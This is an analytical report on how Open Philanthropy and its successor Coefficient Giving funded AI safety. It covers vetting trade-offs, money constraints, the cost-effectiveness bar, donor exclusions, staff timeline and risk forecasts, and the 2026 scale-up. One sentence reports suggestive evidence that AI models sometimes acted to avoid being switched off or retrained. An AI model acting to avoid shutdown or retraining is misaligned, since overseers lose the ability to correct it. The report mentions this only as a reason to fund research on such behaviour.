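With thorough checks, the team can study 50 proposals and fund 25 good ones. With light checks, it can study all 200 and fund 80 good ones and 20 bad ones. Light checks do much more good if money is plentiful and a bad grant merely wastes it. If bad grants also do harm, thorough checks are better only when the average bad grant does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a good grant does good. But if only 50 proposals exist, thorough checks find all 25 good ones, while light checks find 20 and fund 5 bad ones. The team then gains nothing from the hours it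 saves unless it can use them to create new projects.

Aaron Scher drew a similar distinction between well-funded fields with many strong applicants and those with few. In the first case, he argued, existing grantmakers can set a fairly low bar without much loss, although more staff might still help to avoid harmful projects. In the second, which he thought was closer to the situation in 2026, it is unclear what extra grantmakers would do except try to create projects. Jay K replied that even with many strong applicants, a funder cannot simply lower its bar, because its donors may restrict what it can support, how much overhead it can pay for and how much it can risk their reputations.

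### Harmful grants and reputation

The case for caution is strongest where a grant can do lasting damage. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter in the same discussion, thought that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". He agreed that this was a reason for care in AI grantmaking, but thought it would be better for the funder to examine publicly what had gone wrong than to take more of the field's talent. More investigation helps only with dangers that can be discovered at the time, and nobody could have learned everything OpenAI would later do from its plans.

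Applicants may also behave differently once they know that checks are light. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* quotes Habryka as saying that people seeking grants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively and that evaluation often becomes adversarial. Hazell found most applicants fairly honest but said that some were grifters and that spotting them was part of the job. If a funder started approving proposals after a short reading, the share of bad ones might rise, which would make light checks less accurate than they first appeared.

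A mistake can also damage public trust in the funder and its other grantees. Berger wrote in 2024 that journalists had asked whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy, and he agreed that a wider range of funders should support the field. A careless grant to a political group could strengthen suspicion of the funder's influence and harm careful groups it also supports. This argument applies far more to lobbying or a risky experiment than to another year's salaries for a well-run research group, so it does not justify scrutinizing both equally.

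### Experience from other foundations

An AI policy advocacy group shut down in 2025 after the main AI safety funders had declined to support it. Its head argued that these funders were slow to learn because they knew too little about ordinary philanthropy. He looked through staff profiles at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and three other funders, and found a few people who had worked for mainstream charities but no AI safety grantmakers who had previously made grants outside the effective altruism movement.

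He had once run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. His team published written criteria and scored each application against them. A programme could earn up to eight points, for example, for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored qualities that were harder to count. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar and let their grantmakers overrule the scores if they explained why. Open Philanthropy published considerations for its governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and judgement, but it weighed them as a whole instead of giving points.

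His group had failed to win grants, which gave him a reason to criticise the process, and public profiles can omit relevant experience. The comparison with homelessness programmes is also limited, because a county can count apartments, while a funder may not know for years whether a paper on AI law changed anything. One grantmaker told him that if advocacy groups were given a target for meetings with members of Congress, they might arrange many useless ones.

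Written scores may not save time at first, since someone must design them and train people to apply them. They could save time later by discouraging weak applicants from applying and letting part-time reviewers handle routine cases. The critic also suggested that funders hire experienced foundation staff to examine budgets, management and performance, and pay part-time technical advisers to judge the research. Mendel and his generalist colleagues already divided some investigations this way, but all were on the funder's staff.

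## Money, the cost-effectiveness bar and the supply of fundable projects

Larger grants, outside reviewers and lighter vetting raise spending only if the donors will release more money and enough projects meet the cost-effectiveness bar. After 2022, Open Philanthropy could not assume either.

### The loss of money in 2022

The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022. Much of the fall came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which Moskovitz was still heavily invested. Berger reported that by March 2024 the assets had regained about half of the loss, leaving them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Because of the fall, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommended global health charities in 2022, rather than the $500 million it had tentatively planned.

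The collapse of FTX that November was a second shock for AI safety. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Without it, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future philanthropic money for reducing catastrophic risks by more than half.

Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it worked out how far to raise its cost-effectiveness bar. It still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar. Karnofsky (2023) announced on 30 January, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, that the pause had ended about a month earlier.

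Money, or at least uncertainty about money, limited AI grants for up to two months. After that the evidence is mixed. Berger described the 2023 expansion of work on catastrophic risks as "more about staffing than funding", since grants had not yet risen much. But even a team with plenty of staff might have kept its spending flat that year, because the cost-effectiveness bar had gone up.

Donors' spending targets are better evidence. In *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024), an EA Forum post, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had historically concentrated on finding enough outstanding grants to reach Good Ventures' targets, and that it had come much closer to them over the previous couple of years. An organisation that falls short of its donors' targets has money it cannot place, so Berger's account supports the view that something other than money limited spending in most years.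 It also means that money was becoming more of a limit by 2024.

### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

To set the bar, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly every grant that the longtermist teams had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by funders associated with FTX. When comparing two grants, they ranked higher the one they would make if they could make only one. Sometimes they ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next million. They then divided the list into tiers.

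Next they estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% annual return after inflation, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. For a $10 billion fund, that is $800 million or $550 million a year. They assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money, and looked for the tier at which total grants would fit this budget with some room for growth.

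Grants in the top four tiers would now qualify. Those in the fifth would qualify only under certain conditions, one of which was that they took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants were in the top four tiers and another 30% were in the fifth. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would have qualified under the new bar.

The funder based its bar on a budget, which partly guarantees that it can afford everything above the bar. With twice the budget, the team would have set the bar lower on the same list, and more projects would have counted as fundable. Karnofsky agreed that it would be better in theory to estimate the good done by each grant and compare it with the weakest grant the funder would ever make. He had seen several attempts, but none produced numbers he trusted enough to act on.

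Whether a project met the bar also depended partly on staff time. A fifth-tier project could miss it because it needed a long investigation. A larger team might have been able to investigate it without neglecting better grants, so the staff shortage may explain why some projects seemed to fall short on merit.

Berger's example of a grant that the new bar would have excluded was Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy when FTX's promises made money look abundant. Conferences and workshops used the building, but after FTX collapsed it no longer seemed worth the price, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell it. Berger regretted the damage to effective altruism's reputation. He did not think it was a big problem in itself that the grant fell below the later bar, because a funder that had made no such grants before its expected money halved would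 have been too cautious.

The budget already had room for the 2024 plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks without lowering the cost-effectiveness bar. Karnofsky estimated that longtermist spending would have to roughly double to use up the capital within about 20 years.

The donors have probably relaxed that budget since. A $20 billion fortune, which a critic on the EA Forum used as a minimum in 2024, would support $1.6 billion a year for 20 years. Half of that is $800 million, less than the roughly $1 billion that Good Ventures was expected to give to AI work alone in 2026. Either the fortune is now well above $20 billion, or Tuna and Moskovitz have accepted faster spending than Karnofsky planned.

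### The value of the next dollar

Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns to grantmaking where it lacks clear data. This means that each 1% increase in a field's funding does the same amount of good, whatever the starting level. If *F* is the field's total funding and *k* measures how much good work is available to fund, the total good is *k* × ln(*F*) and the next dollar adds *k*/*F*.

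If a field expects $1 billion a year and loses a donor who would have given $600 million of it, funding falls to $400 million and the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good as before. Many strong projects lose their support, and a remaining funder that kept its old bar would find far more projects above it than it could pay for. The collapse of FTX therefore gave Open Philanthropy a reason both to raise its bar and to move money from other causes into catastrophic risks.

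Under the same formula, if total funding doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, the next dollar does half as much good as before. A funder willing to accept half the return could therefore spend twice as much. On this model, a field always has more uses for money, but it can run out of uses that meet a given cost-effectiveness bar. When leaders said they had enough money, they meant enough to fund the projects that met the bar they had chosen.

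Returns to funding change less smoothly in real fields than in the formula. If only five organisations can do a certain kind of research and all five are fully funded, the next dollar may achieve almost nothing until someone starts a sixth.

### How fast fundable work grew

Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had grown by around 50% a year. In the same formula, this means *k* rises by 50% a year, and spending can rise at the same rate without lowering the value of the last dollar. Open Philanthropy could then double its spending in about 1.7 years and keep its bar. If the set grew by 20% a year, doubling would take 3.8 years, so the plan to double "over the next few years" allowed for growth in projects to slow considerably.

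He attributed the growth to the rising number of people working on catastrophic risks but did not explain how staff had measured the growth. They could count only the projects they knew about, a weakness the estimate shared with Favaloro's search for missed grants.

Later spending suggests that there was more fundable work than these estimates implied. Growth of 50% a year would have multiplied fundable work by 2.25 between 2024 and 2026, while the funder's AI commitments were on course to rise about sixfold. The supply may have grown faster than before, the funder may have accepted lower returns, or its staff may have found projects they had previously missed. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

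Some of the new supply came from organisations that Coefficient Giving already supported. It encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four, and was roughly tripling its capacity. Expansion like this buys more work, but when a grantee raises salaries to keep its existing staff, some of the money pays more for the same work.

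### Scher's argument

The case for hiring more grantmakers usually starts from unspent money, but Aaron Scher argued in a comment of 20 July 2026 on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that unspent money does not settle whether to hire. He asked when a funder would say it was a bad time to hire grantmakers, since almost everyone thinks their own team needs more capacity. He then described four situations and what grantmakers could do in each.

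| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Choose among them, which may not take many people | Fund most of them with a fairly low bar, and screen out harmful projects |
| **Few strong applicants** | Raise money, or leave to do direct work | No obvious task, unless they can create good projects |

Scher placed AI safety in 2026 at the bottom right because Coefficient Giving had more money than it could spend on projects it believed in. He reasoned that, without good evidence that active grantmaking works, the funder might do better to stop hiring and let its grantmakers do direct work, or to spend more on ordinary field-building.

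Scher was right that money and a lack of strong applicants do not by themselves justify more grantmakers, but his four situations leave out the renewals already waiting in Coefficient Giving's queue. The grantmaker "cb" had written that Coefficient Giving felt "more constrained by evaluating or creating new funding opportunities than directing $ to them". Evaluating a waiting proposal needs only staff time, while creating an opportunity also needs a founder, and Scher's doubts apply to that second task.

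Jay K replied two days later that he was not sure which situation the field was in. He thought it might have many strong applicants if one values "defence in depth", building many partial protections in case some fail. He agreed that the case for hiring was confused if strong applicants were scarce, and he suspected that experience in business might count against active grantmaking. He also pointed to attempts that people could study, but gave no results for them. These included research organisations started by Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up scientific teams, and projects by Coefficient Giving's own staff.

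The answer to Scher's question depends on what a recruit would otherwise do. For example, a recruit might be able to spend a year either founding an organisation, with an even chance of success, or running four searches for other founders. If an organisation started through a search is on average half as valuable as one the recruit would have founded, the searches do more good when more than one in four leads to an organisation that would not otherwise exist. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published such a success rate, so neither Scher nor a candidate could make the comparison with real numbers.

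Coefficient Giving's commitments soon after his comment make the bottom right a less convincing description. In August 2026 alone, it committed about as much to AI safety as it had in all of 2025. It must have found projects it wanted to fund, though a few very large grants may account for much of the total.

### Projects started with the funder's help

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving described two large grants to new organisations. It had recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. It had also given Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved that grant 12 days after their first conversation with him.

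These grants show that a new organisation can absorb a lot of money quickly. The $160 million for Resolution is more than five recruits would move in a year at Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million each, although the hours spent on the grant are unknown. The grants are weaker evidence that active grantmaking works. Coefficient Giving presented Resolution as an example of larger grants and Tsimerman's institute as one of faster decisions, and did not credit either to a search for a founder. Irving and Tsimerman might have looked for money anyway, and both organisations are too young to judge by their results.

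A clearer test began the same month with Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects. Ryan Fugate led the project. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially employees of leading AI companies, could achieve more by founding something of their own. Tailwind had no results at launch. A useful evaluation would count the organisations it helps to start, estimate how many of the founders would have gone ahead without it, and subtract the value of any safety work they gave up at their companies.

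Coefficient Giving's diagnosis differed from Scher's. The organization said there were more promising projects than founders and staff to work on them. If so, more grantmakers would help only if they could persuade suitable people to change jobs.

### Work that Good Ventures would not fund

A good project could also fail to get money because the main donors did not want to support it. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few smaller areas and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field.

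Good Ventures did not list them. Berger's one example from AI was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, a possible new field that his staff had been interested in exploring. Later that year, Todd (2024) gave his own list in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*. The list included many Republican-leaning think tanks and organisations linked to the rationalist community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning from which much early AI safety work came. Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, so its withdrawal could leave a group with few other funders.

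Moskovitz said in the discussion of Berger's post that every cause took some of his energy as well as his money, and that the energy was harder to give when he lacked conviction. Even political work he believed in made him anxious about retribution. Berger said staff would therefore apply a higher bar to grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". The donors' attention was the scarce resource for such grants, and hiring another grantmaker would not increase it.

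That November, Muehlhauser described the limits more broadly, writing in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (Muehlhauser 2024) that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had "limited funding, staff, and knowledge". When his team declined good work, he said, it was very often because another funder was better placed to support it or because the team had other priorities that quarter. He also said Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. With help from the more than 20 others, staff had moved tens of millions of dollars of non-Good Ventures money in the past year to organisations working on catastrophic risks.

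Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said this exclusion had fuzzy boundaries and was much narrower than critics claimed. He denied that the exclusion was holding such work back. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, but his team had found only a few projects above its bar in years of searching.

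Oliver Habryka did not believe this. He argued that other funders rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged, and that this gave people considering work with the political right a strong reason not to start. He also thought that Muehlhauser had little contact with most of the people who could do such work well. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found money for that work, and that Good Ventures directly funded many groups that dealt with Republicans.

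If Habryka was right, the donors' exclusions had reduced the supply of projects. A founder who expects the largest funder to refuse may never write a proposal, and a grantmaker who later searches the field will find nobody. Muehlhauser's years of searching are good evidence that few strong projects existed, but they do not show how many would have existed if Good Ventures had been willing to pay. The 5% figure likewise leaves out grants that nobody requested, because it measures only those that Good Ventures stopped making.

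Good Ventures relaxed some of its exclusions in October 2025. It became open to research on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. Staff did not expect this to change much, because they were already working with more outside donors. The exclusions were too small to explain much of the slow growth in AI spending before 2025, but they could have prevented a particular kind of project from existing.

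### Donors from the AI companies

Employees and founders of AI companies may soon give far more money to philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. An annual payout of 10% would be nearly $40 billion, which Berger compared in his interview with Smith to four or five Gates Foundations.

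That estimate covers all causes and assumes both listings go ahead. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, but the pledges are not legally binding. Donors can also leave money in donor-advised funds for years. When asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals.

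Even a small share would greatly increase demand for grantmakers. If 1% of $40 billion went to AI safety each year, and each grantmaker could place $30 million a year, the field would need about 13 more grantmakers. A 5% share would require about 67, more than the 30 to 60 that Hazell estimated were working full-time across the whole field. Larger grants would reduce these numbers, but new donors may also want separate advice and may reject recommendations after an adviser has done the work.

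New funders also compete for the same staff. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. He was not an AI safety grantmaker, but a new foundation could recruit one in the same way.

Coefficient Giving has a reason to spend faster now because it expects this money. On the logarithmic model, a dollar given before the other donors arrive does more good than one given afterwards. Coefficient Giving added that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. Open Philanthropy had also lowered its bar when it expected tens of billions from FTX, and had to raise it again when the money did not come. This time the wealth belongs to many people instead of one, but much of it still depends on the share prices of two companies.

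## Timeline and risk estimates inside the funder, and how they entered its plans

How much a funder wants to spend on AI safety depends partly on when its leaders expect transformative AI and how dangerous they think it will be. Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed about both. They published few numerical estimates, almost all before 2023.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He used the term for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He expected mostly good results, but thought that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. Berger quoted the 10% estimate with approval in March 2025.

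Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast in 2020, when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her method, "biological anchors", uses facts about brains and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. One hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, another from the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution. In simplified form, the model becomes affordable in the first year when:

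**largest training budget × computation per dollar ≥ computation required**

The left side grows as developers spend more and chips improve. The right side shrinks as researchers find better algorithms, and Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three and a half years until it reached a limit. Her hypotheses' central estimates of the 2020 requirement ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a ten-trillion-fold range, so the forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each hypothesis.

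Epoch AI's comparison of published forecasts lists Cotra's model as giving an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, with a median of 2052. Her personal median was about 2050. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that the date when training becomes affordable was only a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, which might be sooner or later.

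Two years later, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, as *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) noted on 3 August 2022. She now gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AI able to automate other sciences too. She had also decided that such a system would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made it cheaper to train.

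In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. His 2021 blog series, *The Most Important Century*, put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Cotra's estimates for 2036, which are roughly comparable, were about 15% in 2020 and 35% in 2022. Her 2022 revision, the largest on record, came before the release of ChatGPT and a few months before she took over technical grantmaking.

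Karnofsky did not treat Cotra's dates as precise. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. In an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared the debate with climate science. He wrote that climate scientists argue about details that depend on numbers nobody can estimate well, but that this is no reason to dismiss their broad conclusions. A funder that reasons this way might not change its budget much when one researcher's median estimate moves by ten years.

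### Estimates of the danger

Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, first estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070. He raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022.

Karnofsky gave a range instead. In late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. In a December 2025 discussion, a commenter who appears to be Karnofsky said that the top of his range would now be lower, perhaps around 50%. If the comment is his, one of the funder's founders lowered the top of his risk range while colleagues' timelines shortened. Shorter timelines can make a funder feel more urgency even if its estimate of the danger does not rise.

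### No house view

In the October 2023 Q&A, a member of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team, which compares different kinds of grants on catastrophic risks, wrote that the organisation had no house view on AI timelines or "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The team's rough cost-effectiveness estimates depended heavily on assumptions about both. The team was considering regular surveys of senior leaders to learn how their views varied, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any such surveys.

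Staff forecasts varied widely. Tom Davidson deliberately left most evidence about current AI systems out of his 2021 model, which gave an 11% chance by 2050 in Epoch AI's comparison, against 47% for Cotra's. Differences like these are common within organisations. Toby Ord, a philosopher, recalled that in a 2017 exercise, eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave medians between 2024 and 2079, with the middle of the group at 2034.

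Without a house view from the funder, a researcher who wants to correlate estimates with spending has to choose one person's. Cotra's medians are the easiest to find, but she did not control the AI budget in 2020 or 2022. Karnofsky had more influence over it, and his 2021 forecast put the midpoint about ten years later than Cotra's. Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz do not appear to have published comparable figures. Two medians from Cotra and one from Karnofsky are also too few to correlate with eight years of spending.

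Publication dates can mislead as well. By December 2021, Davidson had built the basic version of a later model of how quickly AI might advance as computing grows. Open Philanthropy published the model over a year later, and colleagues may have acted on its conclusions before then.

A median may also be the wrong number to plan around. Suppose a grantmaker thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that a grant would do five times as much good in that case as in any other. The early scenario then accounts for about 56% of the grant's expected value, so the grantmaker would plan mainly for early arrival even if their honest median were decades away.

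### The dispute over which beliefs guided grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that long timelines had held back the right grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long and its risk estimates too low, and that these beliefs had controlled its funding. He remembered its staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views represented by Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher risk estimate had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

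William MacAskill, a philosopher, replied that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected transformative AI sooner than the estimate in Cotra's report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone familiar with the funder's decisions wrote that many staff had median timelines below 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that many also thought grants could do more in worlds with short timelines and high risk. The commenter believed most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at such worlds.

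Both accounts rest on memory, and nobody in the discussion classified the grants to check. The accounts may also be compatible. Staff could have chosen projects suited to short timelines, while senior leaders set total spending with longer timelines in mind. If so, Yudkowsky would be wrong about the kinds of grants but could be right about the total.

Open Philanthropy had tried to test its own views with an essay contest. After *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* gave the results, a reader asked how they had changed the funder's mind. Berger wrote that one winning entry, from the Forecasting Research Institute, posed an especially strong challenge to the funder's thinking, but he did not report any new estimate. A participant in the 2025 discussion complained that all the prize money had gone to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

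### Statements since 2023

From 2024 the leaders said which way their beliefs were moving but did not give a year. In 2024 Cotra began planning for transformative AI within a few years, but she was deciding which scenario deserved preparation, and that decision does not reveal her new median. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser referred to "our AI timelines", as if his team's views had at least moved in the same direction.

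| Date | Person | Arrival of transformative AI | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% within 20 years | Possible global catastrophe |
| 2020 | Cotra | Median about 2050 | No figure |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | About 50% by 2060 | No figure |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | No median | About 5% by 2070 |
| May 2022 | Carlsmith | No median | Above 10% by 2070 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Median about 2040 | No figure |
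| Late 2022 | Karnofsky | No new figure | Rejected confidence below 10% or above 90% |
| March 2024 | Berger | Expected "more transformative outcomes" | Problem more important than he had thought |
| March 2025 | Berger | Timelines "seemingly shortened" | Good outcomes most likely, catastrophe possible |
| May 2026 | Muehlhauser | Timelines becoming shorter | No figure |
| September 2026 | Oehlsen | Possibly within the next few years | No figure |

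### From beliefs to the budget

A funder's beliefs about AI can change its budget, the kinds of grants it makes, or the number of people it wants to hire.

The clearest case of a budget change began at the end of 2022, when Open Philanthropy reviewed how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between global health and catastrophic risks. It judged causes by how important they were, how much other funders neglected them, and how likely progress was. Berger wrote in March 2024 that AI had become less neglected in public debate but still attracted little other philanthropic money. New laws and government safety institutes had made progress look more likely. Rapid advances in AI had also raised his estimate of the problem's importance, though some colleagues had already expected them and were less surprised.

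The review led to the plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks, but Berger's new beliefs about AI were only one reason for it. The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the loss of FTX's money were also reasons to favour catastrophic risks over global health, so leaders who had not changed their minds about AI could have supported the plan too.

The reader who called the plan "wildly conservative" in 2024 relied on other people's forecasts, many of which put transformative AI within ten years and a fair number within five. Published estimates also often attributed more than half of all existential risk to AI. The reader doubted that a shortage of good projects would prevent the funder from spending over $300 million a year on AI, and argued that training newcomers, independent research and automating safety research might all absorb large sums. The reader admitted to possible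 bias, because they worked on AI risk and their career prospects were linked to Open Philanthropy's funding.

The reader also compared AI spending with the donors' whole fortune, which made it look too small. If $20 billion has to last 20 years, it supports about $1.6 billion a year for all causes. The reader's guess of $150 million for AI is about 9% of that, and the doubled figure of $300 million is about 19%.

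The objection was stronger against the length of the plan. Karnofsky had based the cost-effectiveness bar on capital that would last 20 to 50 years, and a donor who expects transformative AI within ten has reason to spend sooner. A 5% return after inflation allows these yearly budgets:

| Years the money must last | Share of starting capital spent each year | From $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% | $1.1 billion |
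| 20 | 8% | $1.6 billion |
| 10 | 13% | $2.6 billion |
| 5 | 23% | $4.6 billion |

Shortening the spending horizon from 20 years to ten raises the yearly budget by about 60%. A much larger increase in AI spending would also require moving money from other causes, expecting AI to arrive even earlier, or making up for years of spending below the plan. Few donors would plan to run out of money by their median date for transformative AI, since they would see an even chance of it arriving later. A staff member responded to the reader by pointing to the shortage of grantmakers and did not defend the horizon.

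By March 2025 AI timelines seemed shorter, and the leaders were considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. Berger still called it an open question. A year later, Good Ventures was eager to spend significantly faster. Berger also saw more good projects in general, partly because of new technologies and cuts in government aid, and said that faster AI progress raised the stakes.

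### From beliefs to the kinds of grants

Shorter timelines can change which grants a funder makes without changing how much it spends. A scholarship for a new doctoral student may produce an independent researcher in five years, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in three. A funder that expects transformative AI within three years may prefer to expand an experienced team.

Shorter timelines also led Muehlhauser to shift to active grantmaking. In Coefficient Giving's recruitment post of May 2026, he wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. With a few years rather than decades, his team had to look for founders itself instead of waiting for someone to propose a missing project.

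Claire Zabel's short-timelines team, launched in 2025, plans only for the early arrival of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams specialise by subject and spread their work across early and late scenarios. The funder can therefore put more weight on early arrival by expanding one team, without asking all its grantmakers to agree on a date.

Better AI models can also change what is worth funding even if a grantmaker's timeline estimates stay the same. By early 2025, researchers had found suggestive evidence that models sometimes acted to avoid being switched off or retrained. Berger expected technical research to become more productive as models grew capable enough for researchers to test predictions about such behaviour, which would be a reason to fund more experiments.

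### From beliefs to hiring

Muehlhauser's shift to active grantmaking also connects beliefs about timelines with staff numbers, because active grantmaking takes more hours per dollar, so his team wanted more grantmakers. If spending rose after they arrived, both the new hires and the change in timeline estimates would have contributed.

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy postponed a search for someone to run its work on lead exposure because it had not yet decided, in the review, how much money each side would get. It opened the joint hiring round for catastrophic risks that September. Berger later described the 2023 expansion as preparation for more grants in future years.

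The invented team from earlier shows why it can be impossible to divide the credit for an increase in grants between shorter timelines and more grantmakers. Its four grantmakers place $40 million a year, which is also the most its donors will release while they think transformative AI is decades away. If the donors came to expect it sooner, they would release $80 million, but placing that much would take eight grantmakers.

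| | Four grantmakers | Eight grantmakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Donors keep long timelines** | $40 million | $40 million |
| **Donors adopt shorter timelines** | $40 million | $80 million |

Spending doubles only if both changes happen. The extra $40 million can't be divided between hiring and shorter timelines, because removing either one would eliminate the whole increase. If the leaders hire only when their timelines shorten, an outsider will see spending rise from $40 million to $80 million but will never observe the effect of either change alone.

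Hiring and beliefs about timelines sometimes change separately, so it makes some sense to distinguish between them. Leaders with shorter timelines can make larger grants or check them less closely without hiring anyone. A funder can also replace staff who leave while its leaders' beliefs stay the same. The most useful evidence comes from periods when one changed and the other did not. Cotra shortened her timelines in August 2022, for example, but the technical team seems to have stayed very small until late 2024. Changing beliefs can even delay hiring. Muehlhauser put off expanding his team because his priorities kept shifting.

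### The reasons given for the 2026 scale-up

In September 2026, Emily Oehlsen gave the fullest public account of how beliefs affected spending, in Coefficient Giving's announcement that it was scaling up its AI and biosecurity work. She wrote that many experts now thought transformative AI might come sooner than they had expected, potentially within the next few years. Her own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. She was uncertain about these projections, but thought most of the funder's work was worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

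Her other reason was a potential wave of new donations, though she wrote that it was unclear how much money would come or when. Preparing for it could justify spending sooner even if nobody's timelines had changed, because organisations need time to grow.

Several of the changes Oehlsen described raised spending without requiring more staff. In the spring, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking. Staff shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving had made for catastrophic risks also came that year. Beliefs about AI could therefore have raised spending in 2026 through larger and faster grants as well as hiring. Even after these changes, Oehlsen called staff time the main obstacle to greater impact.

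She did not estimate how much of the increase came from shorter timelines and how much from the prospect of new donations. Coefficient Giving was also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, where shorter AI timelines give much less reason to hurry. The prospect of new donations and Good Ventures' wish to give faster are more likely to explain those increases, and may also explain part of the rise in AI spending.

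## Whether spending followed hiring, money or beliefs

Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, never published a continuous series of figures for AI grants from 2019 to 2026. Staff gave totals in annual letters, job advertisements and forum posts, but those totals cover slightly different kinds of work. They still allow a rough test of what spending followed, because staff numbers, the donors' money and the leaders' beliefs did not always change in the same years.

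### The spending figures

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | All GCR grants | Up more than sevenfold | Berger, March 2024 |
| 2022 | Technical grants recommended | About $25 million | Cotra, October 2023 |
| 2023, to mid-October | Technical grants recommended | A similar amount | Cotra, October 2023 |
| 2024 | Technical grants made | $40 million | Mendel, November 2025 |
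| 2024 | All technical giving | $46 million | Berger, March 2026 |
| 2024 | Commitments to technical research projects | Roughly $50 million | Berger, March 2025 |
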